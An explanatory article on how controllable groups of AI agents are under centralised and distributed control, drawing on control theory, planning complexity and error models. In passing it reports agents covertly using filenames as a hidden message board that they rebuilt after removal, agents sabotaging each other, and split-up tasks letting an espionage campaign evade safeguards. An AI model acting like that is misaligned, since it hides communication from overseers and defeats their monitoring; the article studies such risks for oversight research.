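# Controllability of groups of AI agents under centralised and distributed control

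## What centralised and distributed control mean for groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. Most of today's agents consist of a language model and software that carries out the model's choices and feeds the results back to it. When a group of agents is under centralised control, one agent or authority makes the decisions that direct the others. Under distributed control, which much of the literature calls decentralised, the agents make those decisions themselves, alone or with their peers. The choice between the two may affect how well the group does its work, how much harm it does, and how easily people can steer, correct or stop it. Most published comparisons measure task success or harm, and few directly measure how well people can correct the group.

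For example, a manager at a battery maker might ask for a report on four competitors, with the instruction to use only financial figures from audited accounts. Under centralised control, the manager writes to a single agent, the orchestrator, which divides the task among four worker agents, one for each competitor, and combines their results. The workers see only the task descriptions that the orchestrator writes, not the manager's message. If the orchestrator leaves the instruction out of one description, that worker has no reason to avoid a figure from a trade blog. The workers then send their findings to the orchestrator, which has a second chance to apply the instruction before it sends the report to the manager.

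Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a product of this kind. A lead agent plans the research, creates subagents to search in parallel, reads what they return and decides whether to create more. Early task descriptions could be too vague. When the lead agent passed on little more than a request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

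Suppose the manager instead gives the same report to five peers, posting the request on a message board that all five can read. No intermediary can drop the instruction, but no agent is responsible for enforcing it either. The five must agree on who covers which competitor, what the fifth agent does, whether a half-year statement counts as audited, and when the report is finished. If one reads the instruction strictly and another loosely, the report will mix two kinds of figures unless a peer notices. If the manager changes the instruction an hour later, all five have to read the new message and apply it. With the orchestrator's team, the manager only has to message the orchestrator, but then depends on it to pass the change on.

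In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one centralised and one distributed system, and they treat the two types as the ends of a continuous scale from 0 to 1. In their centralised system, a controller makes a plan, selects workers, reviews each result, and orders a redo or a new plan if a result falls short. In the distributed system, whichever agent holds a piece of work either does it, splits it, or forwards it to another agent.

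### Four arrangements as message graphs

A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. One can draw it as a graph, with a dot for each agent and a line between each pair that can exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, defines this graph formally. Each agent in it has a language model that reasons, a set of possible actions, a memory, and a rule that maps the history of what it has done and observed to its next action. The agent adds each action and its result to this history, then chooses again. Topology matters for steering because an instruction can change what an agent does only if it enters that agent's history, either directly or through another agent's message.

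Their four group arrangements differ in which lines exist and in what happens at the centre. In the counts below, n is the number of agents, including any orchestrator, and each line is assumed to be two-way.

| Arrangement | Who directs the work | Links for n agents | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No agent; an aggregator outside the n joins the outputs | n | 5 | 20 |
| Centralised | The orchestrator | n − 1 | 4 | 19 |
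| Distributed, fully connected | The agents, by discussion and consensus | n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 190 |
| Hybrid, with m links between workers | The orchestrator, with some direct exchange among workers | n − 1 + m | 5 to 10 | 20 to 190 |

The distributed row shows the densest case. Peers in a chain, each linked only to its neighbours, need just n − 1 links, the same number as an orchestrator and its workers. A hybrid group in which every worker can message every other has the same graph as a fully connected group of peers. The two groups differ only in whether one agent has the authority to direct the rest, which the graph doesn't show.

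A group with few links can still have heavy traffic. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead, the extra work a group does compared with a single agent, at 285 per cent for centralised groups and 263 per cent for fully connected peers, although the centralised design has fewer links in all but the smallest groups. An orchestrator that goes through several rounds with every worker uses its few links heavily. Overhead was 515 per cent for hybrid groups, which combine both kinds of exchange, and 58 per cent for independent groups.

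The designer's drawing can also be wrong, because a group that looks independent in it may have links that nobody planned. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts shared files as well as messages among these channels. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to work separately used filenames inside an internal software store as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

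### Who decides, who can talk, who owns

The word "centralised" commonly covers several things. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes centralised orchestration both as one orchestrator's authority over the whole collaboration and as a network with a controller at its centre. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts centralised, decentralised and hybrid control under a single heading for communication topology and control flow. But decision authority, topology and ownership can vary separately, so a claim about one may be false of the others. The distinction matters little for a typical orchestrator with workers, because the agent at the centre of the network also makes the decisions and a single company usually owns the whole system.

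The independent arrangement has a centre, but the centre makes no decisions. Every agent sends its output to one aggregator, so the graph is a star. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator only joins the outputs together without comparing them, so giving it instructions would not help someone correct the group's work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which one agent is nominally in charge but all the agents can talk to each other. The company asked groups of agents to build a web-based fantasy game. In one version of the prompt, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but all of them kept access to a shared forum and a shared code store. The title made little difference, and the games were poor with or without it. The result suggests some caution about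 authority that exists only in a prompt, but it concerns task performance on one kind of project and does not show that hierarchy is useless for steering. A lead agent has much firmer control over its workers when it creates them, writes everything they know about the task and receives all their results than when they have merely been told to obey it.

One company can also own a group of peers. In another experiment, Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same prompt and access to a shared forum. The agents chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether a reported flaw was real and new. Ownership and the final decision on findings were therefore centralised, while the choice of where to search was distributed. Whether the group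 counts as centralised depends on which decisions are meant.

Online marketplaces have the opposite mixture. If forty sellers each send their own agent to trade on a platform, each agent makes its own offers, but the platform's operator sets the rules that all of them must follow. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate governance tier, between a system that one organisation governs entirely and an open environment with no central authority. The operator may be able to change the rules for everyone in an afternoon but have no control over the price a given agent asks.

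When someone tries to correct a group of agents, the location of decisions determines whom they need to address. The topology determines whether the correction can get from there to the other agents, and by which routes a contrary message might reach them. Ownership determines whether the person is entitled to give the order.

### Controllability, safety and task performance

Controllability is the degree to which an overseer can change or stop what the group does. The overseer is the person or body entitled to correct or stop the group. Controllability has four measurable parts. Reach is the share of agents that receive a correction, and speed is how long the correction takes to change their behaviour. Persistence is whether the change lasts, for instance after an agent hands its work to another that never received the correction. Burden is the money, time and work lost to the correction,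 plus its side effects.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the international standards bodies, defines controllability slightly differently, as a property that allows a controller to intervene in how a system functions. The system must make its state visible to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Under centralised control, an orchestrator keeps an overview of the whole task, and *InconLens* (2026), a study of tools for diagnosing agent failures, points out that the orchestrator's messages summarise where the work stands. Under distributed control, an overseer of five peer agents has to read five histories, or a forum that may not contain everything. However, the orchestrator writes its own summary, so any errors in it are passed on to the overseer.

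The controller in the specification is a person or agent outside the system. An orchestrator belongs to the group, so it is not the controller in this sense. If it directs its workers flawlessly but ignores the outside controller, the group has strong central control and almost no controllability.

Safety is the degree to which the group avoids harm, whether or not anyone intervenes. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, so a system that has stopped responding to instructions is unsafe by definition, even if it is idle. This is a sensible precaution in engineering, but when comparing arrangements it is better to define safety separately from control. Otherwise one cannot ask whether more control makes a group safer.

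Finally, task performance is how well the group does what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Most figures in the literature measure task performance. For example, Kim and colleagues found that on a set of financial analysis tasks, centralised groups scored 0.631 on average and fully connected peers 0.609, against 0.349 for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, centralised groups scored 0.282 and peers 0.332, both below the single agent's 0.568. These scores do not measure whether a person could have stopped a group halfway, or what damage a bad run would have done.

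A group of agents can be safe but hard to correct. Anthropic's research system searches and reads, so its mistakes mostly waste time and money. The version the company described in 2025 was highly centralised, but its lead agent had to wait for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they ran. A user who saw after two minutes that a subagent was researching the wrong company might have been able to cancel the whole run, but could not have redirected that subagent through the lead agent, even though correcting it early would have wasted the least work.

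A group of agents can also do harm because it is easy to steer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude agents in an espionage campaign. Anderson reports that the operators had the work split into pieces that each looked innocent and were carried out by other agents, which got the campaign past the safeguards. Whether a group is controllable depends on who is trying to control it, and a structure that reliably passes on instructions will do so for whoever is at the top. Anthropic was entitled to stop the hackers, but its monitoring failed to catch tasks that had been split up in this way.

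### One principal or several

Agents in a group with one principal are at least supposed to want the same outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with a common goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation among agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market. Conflict can arise even when every agent serves its own principal perfectly. For example, if the battery maker's agents buy data from a vendor's sales agent, the two sides can still fight over the price because their principals' interests diverge.

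Agents with a single owner can still come into conflict. Anthropic gave three agents the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and they began to sabotage one another. A single owner can resolve such a conflict by withdrawing two of the three contradictory tasks. If the tasks come from three different companies, each company can call off only its own agent, so stopping all three agents requires an agreement between the companies or an authority over them.

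In most current deployments, one actor orchestrates a team of agents, according to Schmidt Sciences' call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. It adds that more complex groups with several principals are beginning to emerge on shared infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives examples of single-owner teams, such as Claude Code, a programming tool that delegates parts of a job to subagents, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on one task. *InconLens* describes the centralised design as among the most widely used for such teams. It is less certain how common these teams are outside the AI companies. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that businesses owned plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose, with coding tools as the main exception.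 This finding is tentative because the sample was small and the market changes quickly.

The second principal may enter the system without the company deciding to let it in. Consumers have started to send their own agents to use customer-service systems, and Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can go on classing such a system as wholly its own. The system may have workers arranged in a star around one orchestrator and an off switch that stops them all, while the "customer" is an agent that acts for someone else and that the switch does not stop.

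## What mathematics shows about steering a group from one point or many

In control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering machines, a system is controllable if some input can move it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. This definition sets no limit on how much effort the input takes and doesn't require the system to stay in the chosen state afterwards. It therefore shows only what an overseer could make a group do in principle.

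### Kalman's rank condition

The textbook model is the linear equation x' = Ax + Bu, where x is a list of n numbers describing the system's state, x' is how fast those numbers change, and u is the input the operator chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and the matrix B describes how the input directly affects it. For a car on a straight road, x contains two numbers, position and speed. The pedals change the speed directly and the position only through the speed.

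Kalman's rank condition tests whether the input can bring the system to any state. It uses the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, up to A^(n−1)B. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state directly, and AB contains the directions that push reaches after passing once through the system's dynamics. The system is controllable exactly when n of these columns are independent, meaning that none of the n is a combination of the others. Higher powers of A add nothing, because their columns are combinations of the earlier ones. For the car, B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 0) are independent, so in this model the pedals alone can bring the car to any position at any speed.

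### One leader and two followers

In *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) apply the condition to groups with a leader, a question they credit to earlier work by Tanner. Their agents are simple machines such as robots, each described by a single number, such as its position along a line. A follower moves towards its neighbours at a speed equal to the sum of the gaps between it and them. Models of how beliefs spread use similar averaging rules. The leader doesn't follow this rule, because the operator sets its position directly.

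Take three agents in a row, with the leader at one end. Its position is u, follower 1 is linked to the leader and to follower 2, and follower 2 is linked only to follower 1. Their positions change as follows:

x₁' = (u − x₁) + (x₂ − x₁) = −2x₁ + x₂ + u

x₂' = x₁ − x₂

This gives B = (1, 0) and AB = (−2, 1). Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the leader can bring the two followers to any pair of positions. For example, to get follower 2 to position 1 with follower 1 at 0, the leader can pull follower 1 far forward, let follower 2 follow, and then pull follower 1 back.

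Now put the leader in the middle, with a follower on each side:

x₁' = u − x₁

x₂' = u − x₂

This time B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, −1). These lie along the same line, so the rank is 1 and there is one direction of movement the leader can't control. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates u and gives (x₁ − x₂)' = −(x₁ − x₂), which shows that the leader can't affect the gap between the followers. If they start 10 metres apart, the gap will be 3.7 metres after one unit of time and 0.5 metres after three, whatever the leader does. The leader can take both followers anywhere together, but it can't steer them apart, because both receive the same signal and respond to it in the same way.

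*Perfectly Controllable Multi-Agent Networks* (2018) gives a quicker test. It uses the Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the patterns it rescales without changing their shape. A group with one leader is controllable exactly when no eigenvector has a zero in the leader's place. For three agents in a row, the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Only the middle place ever contains a zero, so the group can be controlled from either end but not from the middle.

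The middle leader can steer the two followers independently if it can send u₁ to one and u₂ to the other. The equations become x₁' = u₁ − x₁ and x₂' = u₂ − x₂. B now has two columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rank is 2 even without AB.

Separate messages also help a leader hold followers in place, which Kalman's condition doesn't test. The leader at the end of the row can bring follower 2 to position 1 and follower 1 to 0, but it can't keep them there, because at that moment x₂' = −1 and follower 2 is already drifting back. The end leader can hold the followers only when all three agents are at the same position. With separate messages, the middle leader can hold the followers at any two positions by setting u₁ and u₂ equal to those positions.

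### What a broadcast can and cannot do

The result for the middle leader extends to any number of identical followers around a hub. *Interacting with networks* (Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues, 2012) gives an upper limit on what a single leader can control. The agents are sorted into as few cells as possible, with the leader alone in one cell, so that all members of a cell have the same number of neighbours in every other cell. The number of independent directions the leader controls is at most the number of cells minus one. If a hub broadcasts to four identical workers, the hub is one cell and the workers are the other, so the hub controls one direction out of four, the workers' average position.

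Linking the workers to each other does not by itself make a group controllable. If every agent is linked to every other, one leader still controls only the followers' average, and Rahmani and colleagues show that all but one of the agents must be leaders for the group to be controllable. A group can also be uncontrollable when its followers are not symmetric about the leader. In a row of six agents led from the second, one follower is on one side of the leader and four are on the other, but the group is uncontrollable because the eigenvector (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1) has a zero in the leader's position.

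Whether this matters depends on the order. An order to stop is the same for every worker, and in this model a broadcast can always deliver it, because Rahmani and colleagues prove that a leader with a constant signal brings every follower in a connected network into agreement with it. An order for only one worker to change course requires the workers to behave differently, which a broadcast to identical workers can't achieve.

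A leader in a central position brings its followers into agreement faster. In the three-agent row, the gap between leader and followers shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of time when the leader is in the middle, but the slowest part of the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.38 when the leader is at the end. The middle leader is therefore 2.6 times faster, although it is worse at steering the followers apart. Rahmani and colleagues make the general point that giving the leader more links speeds up agreement but raises the chance of a symmetry that blocks control.

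These results assume that all links are equally strong, and different results apply when they are not. A network is structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for almost all link strengths. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) explains how to count the required inputs by finding the largest set of links in which each agent has at most one incoming and one outgoing link. Every agent with no incoming link in the set needs its own input. In a chain of five agents where each passes messages to the next, only the first agent lacks an incoming link, so one input is enough. If an orchestrator sends messages to four workers and they send nothing back, the set can include only one of the four links. The orchestrator and three workers then have no incoming link in the set, so the group needs four inputs.

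By this count, one input can steer a fully connected group of five, because its links include a loop through all its members. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) likewise found, in *Controllability of complex networks*, that dense, even networks need few inputs, that sparse and uneven ones are the hardest to control, and that the agents which need inputs tend not to be the hubs. For Rahmani and colleagues, the fully connected group is the worst case because all link strengths are equal in the agreement model, whereas structural controllability covers "almost all" link strengths and sets aside such exact coincidences. According to *The Controllability and Structural Controllability of Laplacian Dynamics* (2022), symmetric followers need inputs of their own to secure control for every choice of strengths, including those coincidences.

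Followers that respond almost identically can still be hard to steer apart in practice, even when the group passes the test. Suppose the middle leader's second follower responds 10 per cent faster than the first, so that x₂' = 1.1(u − x₂). The columns (1, 1.1) and (−1, −1.21) are independent, so the leader can steer the followers apart. But if both start at 0 and the leader uses a constant signal to separate them by one metre after one unit of time, it has to go to 28.6 metres, which moves the followers to about 18 and 19 metres. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that the energy needed for control depends strongly on how many agents receive inputs directly, and that the energy required is feasible when all of them do.

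Workers that are copies of one language model are close to the symmetric case, so an orchestrator that posts identical text to all of them has little control over which worker does what. The problem comes from giving every worker the same instructions, not from having an orchestrator. Anthropic's research system avoids it by writing a separate task description for each subagent. An orchestrator can also put separate instructions in a single broadcast, if it addresses them ("worker 3: audited accounts only") and each worker has a name and follows only its own part. In the equations, this is the same as sending u₁ and u₂ through a shared channel. The same applies to a person posting on a message board that five peers read.

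### The cost of working out a joint plan

So far we have assumed that the operator knows what each agent should do, but someone has to work that out. If ten agents each have five possible actions, a central planner that compares every combination must consider 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 of them at each step. Under distributed control, each agent chooses among only five actions, but its best choice may depend on what the other nine have seen and will do, so distributed control may save less computation than these counts suggest.

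*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) examines how much harder planning becomes when control is split among several agents. It starts from the Markov decision process, a model in which one decision-maker sees the full state of the world, chooses an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. In the partially observable version, the decision-maker gets only an observation that gives incomplete information about the state. In the decentralised version, two or more agents each get their own observation and choose their own action. They share a reward that depends on all their actions together, so they have no conflict of interest. In every version, the planning problem is to decide whether there is a policy, a rule that turns what an agent has seen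 into actions, whose expected total reward over a fixed number of steps reaches a given threshold.

With one decision-maker and full sight, the problem is P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one decision-maker and partial sight, it is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. With two or more separate agents and partial sight, it is NEXP-complete, or among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly at every choice. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case of the separate agents' problem. Most of them believe that NEXP is also larger than the class of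 problems solvable in exponential time without guessing. If so, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

A polynomial-time method can still be slow for a central planner, because its running time depends on the size of the problem, which includes a table with an entry for every joint action in every state. For the ten agents above and a world of 100 states, that is almost a billion combinations of state and action, before counting where each one leads.

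Planning for separate agents is harder than planning for one because there is usually no simple summary of what the group knows. A single decision-maker that sees only part of the situation can replace its whole history with an estimate of how probable each possible state is, and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that such estimates are not generally available to separate agents. Each agent has to allow for what the others may have seen and how they will respond. The planner therefore has to work with whole histories, and their number grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An agent that makes three decisions, with one of two observations before the second and third, can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories. With five actions it has 5⁷ = 78,125 possible policies, and two such agents have 6.1 billion pairs of policies.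 With ten decisions an agent has 1,023 histories, and the number of its possible policies has 716 digits.

The proof of hardness uses the puzzle of whether a square grid can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in an earlier paper with the same title, turned this puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it without knowing which square the other saw. They incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit for neighbouring squares. They can be sure of avoiding it only if they agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid and both follow it. The grid can be enormous even when its description is short, because 20 binary digits for each coordinate are enough for a trillion squares.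 If the agents could talk after seeing their squares, they would only need to choose tiles that met the rules for those two squares.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, worked out how much communication between agents affects the difficulty of finding the best joint plan in general. The table shows that difficulty in the worst case. NP, in the last row, is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

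| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free and complete messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together leave part of it hidden | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When agents can send each other everything they observe, instantly, accurately and without penalty, sharing everything is always at least as good as any other policy. A team that shares everything can work out what each member would have known if the team had shared less, and can act accordingly, so it never has to do worse. Once all the agents have the same history, they can each calculate the same joint plan and carry out their own part of it, so the group plans exactly as one decision-maker would,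 although no agent is in charge.

Communication is costly in real groups, because messages between language models cost money and take time, and a model can take in only so much text. Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 263 per cent among fully connected peers. The problem also gets easier when the agents' tasks are separate. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, by Goldman and Zilberstein, shows that planning drops to NP-complete if each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world and the agents together observe everything. Four agents that research different companies come close to meeting these conditions, but four that edit the same files do not.

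These results concern only task performance, and only in the worst case. A group can do well without the best possible plan, though a plan guaranteed to be close to the best is just as hard to find in the worst case. Making the problem easier also doesn't always improve the outcome. Pynadath and Tambe note that removing every agent's sensors lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP, and would presumably lower the reward too.

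In a system called STEAM, an agent that learns the team's goal has been achieved tells the others only if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some of them would otherwise carry on, C_mt is the cost of their doing so, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs one cent and carrying on would waste $3 of computing. If the chance of that waste is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 60 cents and the agent sends the message. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.3 cents and the agent stays silent. This rule is sensible for a team that has finished its work, but it would be a poor rule for passing on an overseer's order to stop, because the first agent to hear the order would use its own estimate of the damage to decide whether the rest needed to know.

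### Planning together, acting apart

A single planner can work out a policy for every agent in a group, and the agents can then act separately. Bernstein and colleagues call this "centralized planning for distributed agents". The planner has a model of the whole problem, while each agent acts only on its own observations. Machine learning has a counterpart called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, an algorithm uses all the agents' observations to score their joint behaviour, and adjusts each agent's policy to improve the score. Each policy takes in only what its agent will be able to observe later, so it still works when the shared information is no longer available.

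Two robots that push a box together could learn this way. In simulation, the training algorithm has access to both robots' positions and the box's path, and it rewards the pair when the box moves straight. Each robot learns to adjust its push to the tilt its own sensors detect. On the factory floor, the robots need no link to each other or to a controller.

Control of a group like this is centralised until deployment and distributed afterwards. The designers choose every agent's policy, but they cannot control a running agent unless they built in a way to do so. They can train and install new policies, which changes the behaviour permanently but takes time and requires access to every agent. Or they can give each agent a receiver for a stop signal and include the signal in training. They have to do this before deployment, because a policy maps histories of observations to actions, and if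 no history in training contained the signal, training did not determine how the agent responds to it.

### The price of anarchy

The agents in these planning problems share one reward but lack information. In the opposite case, every agent knows everything but pursues its own interest. Economists and computer scientists measure the resulting loss by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

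The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers want to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. If drivers choose independently, they all take the narrow road, because it never takes longer than an hour and is quicker whenever anyone stays off it. With everyone on it, x = 1 and each driver takes one hour.

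A planner would minimise the average time. A fraction x of the drivers need x hours each and the rest need one hour, so the average is x² + (1 − x). This is smallest at x = 1/2, where its derivative, 2x − 1, is zero. With half the drivers on each road, the average time is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

For any road network in which travel times grow linearly with traffic, 4/3 is the worst possible value. Steeper congestion can make it worse. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, the same calculation gives 2.15. The example also applies to agents that share a resource. Suppose a hundred agents can use either a data service that always answers in 60 seconds or one that takes 0.6 seconds for each agent using it. If they all use the second, each waits 60 seconds. If a coordinator splits them evenly between the two, the average wait falls to 45 seconds.

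The planner's solution needs enforcement because each driver on the wide road spends an hour and would gain by switching to the narrow road, which takes half an hour. The planner could give orders, or it could charge a toll on the narrow road worth x hours of a driver's time. At x = 1/2, the half-hour drive plus the toll is equivalent to the hour on the wide road, so drivers who choose for themselves split evenly. A marketplace operator can steer other people's agents in the same way, without commanding them, if it knows how the delays grow and the agents respond to prices.

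The loss measured by the 4/3 ratio comes from separate interests, not from distributed control. If one company owned all the cars and built them to take into account the delay each causes the others, they could split evenly with no one in charge. The ratio also measures only travel time, not whether anyone could stop the traffic or how many accidents happen.

### How much carries over to language models

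A language-model agent fits the linear model badly. Its state is a history of text, actions and results that grows with each step, and the same message can lead to different actions on two runs. Nobody can write down its matrices A and B, so Kalman's test can't be computed for it.

The argument about broadcasts still holds, because it doesn't depend on linearity. If two workers follow the same rule, start from the same state and receive the same messages, they will do the same thing, whatever the rule is. If each picks its actions partly at random, they may behave differently, but the orchestrator still can't choose which worker does what. Separate messages give an orchestrator the chance to steer each worker individually, but the example's encouraging result no longer holds, because nothing guarantees that a language model will follow the instructions it receives.

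Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that research on aligning AI with human intentions should aim for the kind of guarantee that control theory provides, and that randomness is no reason to give up on such guarantees. Stochastic control already provides proofs that noisy systems stay within bounds with high probability. As an illustration, Perrier treats a model's internal parameters as the state, training updates as the input, and a safety score as a known linear function of the parameters plus noise. Standard methods can then compute how to keep the score near its target. But nobody knows such a function for a real model, so the example shows what a guarantee would look like without bringing one much closer.

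*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the guarantees that exist where language models already help to run power grids, vehicles, communication networks and teams of robots. It covers stability and safety, not whether an operator can redirect the system. The guarantees weaken as the language model gets closer to moment-by-moment control of the machine. If the model only writes controller code that engineers verify before use, all the classical guarantees hold. If it adjusts the targets or limits of a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes, the controller can still keep the machine stable. If the model chooses the actions itself, the evidence of safety is mostly empirical. Du and Chan put groups of models that coordinate through language in this category.

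Du and Chan also sketch how a guarantee could account for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model's settings are never off by more than δ, and the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the settings. A mistake then disturbs the output by at most L × δ, and if the controller can cope with disturbances of that size, the machine stays within a known distance of where it should be. They call this a template rather than a theorem because there is generally no way to know δ. Language models can be confident when they are wrong, so the probabilities they assign to their outputs don't show how large the errors may be.

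For groups, they found only one pattern with a real safety guarantee today, in which a language model proposes commands and a separate filter corrects them. In SwarmGPT, for example, the model proposes waypoints for a swarm of drones, and an optimiser adjusts them before the drones fly. A common type of filter, the control barrier function, changes a command only as much as needed to keep the machine in a safe region. Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, and the filter limits its speed towards the wall, in metres per second, to its distance in metres minus 2. At 5 metres, the limit is 3 metres per second, so the filter leaves a command of 2 unchanged and reduces a command of 4 to 3.

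Such a filter works the same way whether the commands come from one coordinator or from the drones. But it prevents only the dangers its formula covers. The swarm could avoid every wall and still ignore its operator and fly to the wrong town. A filter for office work would need a formula for the distance between a draft report and a harmful one, which is much harder to write than a formula for the distance to a wall.

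Du and Chan found no guarantees that agents which exchange sentences will come to agree. The classical results rely on averaging numbers, and there is no accepted way to average two instructions or to measure how much meaning a message loses when an agent rephrases it. For example, control theory has no measure of the error introduced when an orchestrator shortens "use only financial figures from audited accounts" to "use reliable figures".

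## How a coordinator catches errors and adds its own

An orchestrator introduces an error when it shortens an instruction, but it can also catch its workers' errors. Suppose one of the battery maker's four workers misreads a competitor's accounts and reports thousands of euros as millions. In an independent group, the aggregator pastes the figure into the report. Under centralised control, the orchestrator reads it next to the other three workers' figures, may notice that one company's figure looks a thousand times too large, and can send the worker back to the accounts. Under distributed control, a peer may catch the error if it reads that part of the discussion and objects.

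If no agent catches the wrong figure, other agents may build on it, for example by using it to calculate market shares, which are then wrong for all four companies. The orchestrator can also spoil correct work. It may swap two companies' figures when it combines the results, leave a figure out, or change one that was right. Its effect on accuracy depends on how many errors it catches and how many it adds.

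### A model of error catching

Suppose each of the four workers gets its part wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a single wrong part ruins the report. With no check, the report is right only if all four parts are right, so the group fails with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344.

Now add a coordinator that catches and repairs 70 per cent of errors. Each part is still wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the group fails with probability

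1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.115.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, used this model to compare groups with and without a central check. Banu divided the group's failure probability by one worker's to get an error amplification of 3.44 without the check and 1.15 with it. The first ratio mostly reflects the size of the job, because one agent that did all four parts itself, with the same error rate on each, would also fail with probability 0.344.

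Banu's coordinator adds no errors. If it instead spoils a fraction s of finished reports, the group succeeds with probability (1 − s) × 0.97⁴. With s at 10 per cent, the group fails with probability 0.203, which is still better than with no check. The gain disappears when s reaches about 26 per cent. If the coordinator handles each part separately, it has four chances to do damage, so spoiling 7.2 per cent of the parts is enough to cancel the gain.

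Every result passes through the coordinator, so it is a single point of failure for accuracy. Even if the workers make no errors, the group fails with probability s, the chance that the coordinator spoils a report. When workers are more accurate, the coordinator's checking prevents fewer failures, so fewer errors of its own are enough to cancel the benefit. If each worker errs with probability 0.01, catching the same 70 per cent of errors cuts the group's probability of failure from 0.039 to 0.012, but a coordinator that spoils 2.8 per cent of reports cancels that gain.

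If peers together caught 70 per cent of errors and added none, they would also reduce the failure probability to 0.115. In this model, central control is more accurate only if an orchestrator catches more errors than peers do, or adds fewer.

### When errors are shared

The model assumes that the workers err independently and that the coordinator is equally likely to catch any error. Both assumptions fail if all the agents rely on the same faulty information, such as a wrong exchange rate.

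Shared errors among the workers can make the unchecked report fail less often. If the four workers always err together, the report fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.344, because the errors fall on the same reports. But shared errors are also harder to catch, since four figures that are wrong in the same way look consistent. If this cut the coordinator's detection rate from 70 to 20 per cent, and the workers otherwise erred independently, the group would fail with probability 0.284.

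Shared errors do more direct damage when several agents answer the same question and the majority decides. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine workers that vote on a yes-or-no question. If each worker is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 1.96 per cent of the time. If a shared failure raises each worker's error rate to 80 per cent in 10 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong 11.57 per cent of the time overall.

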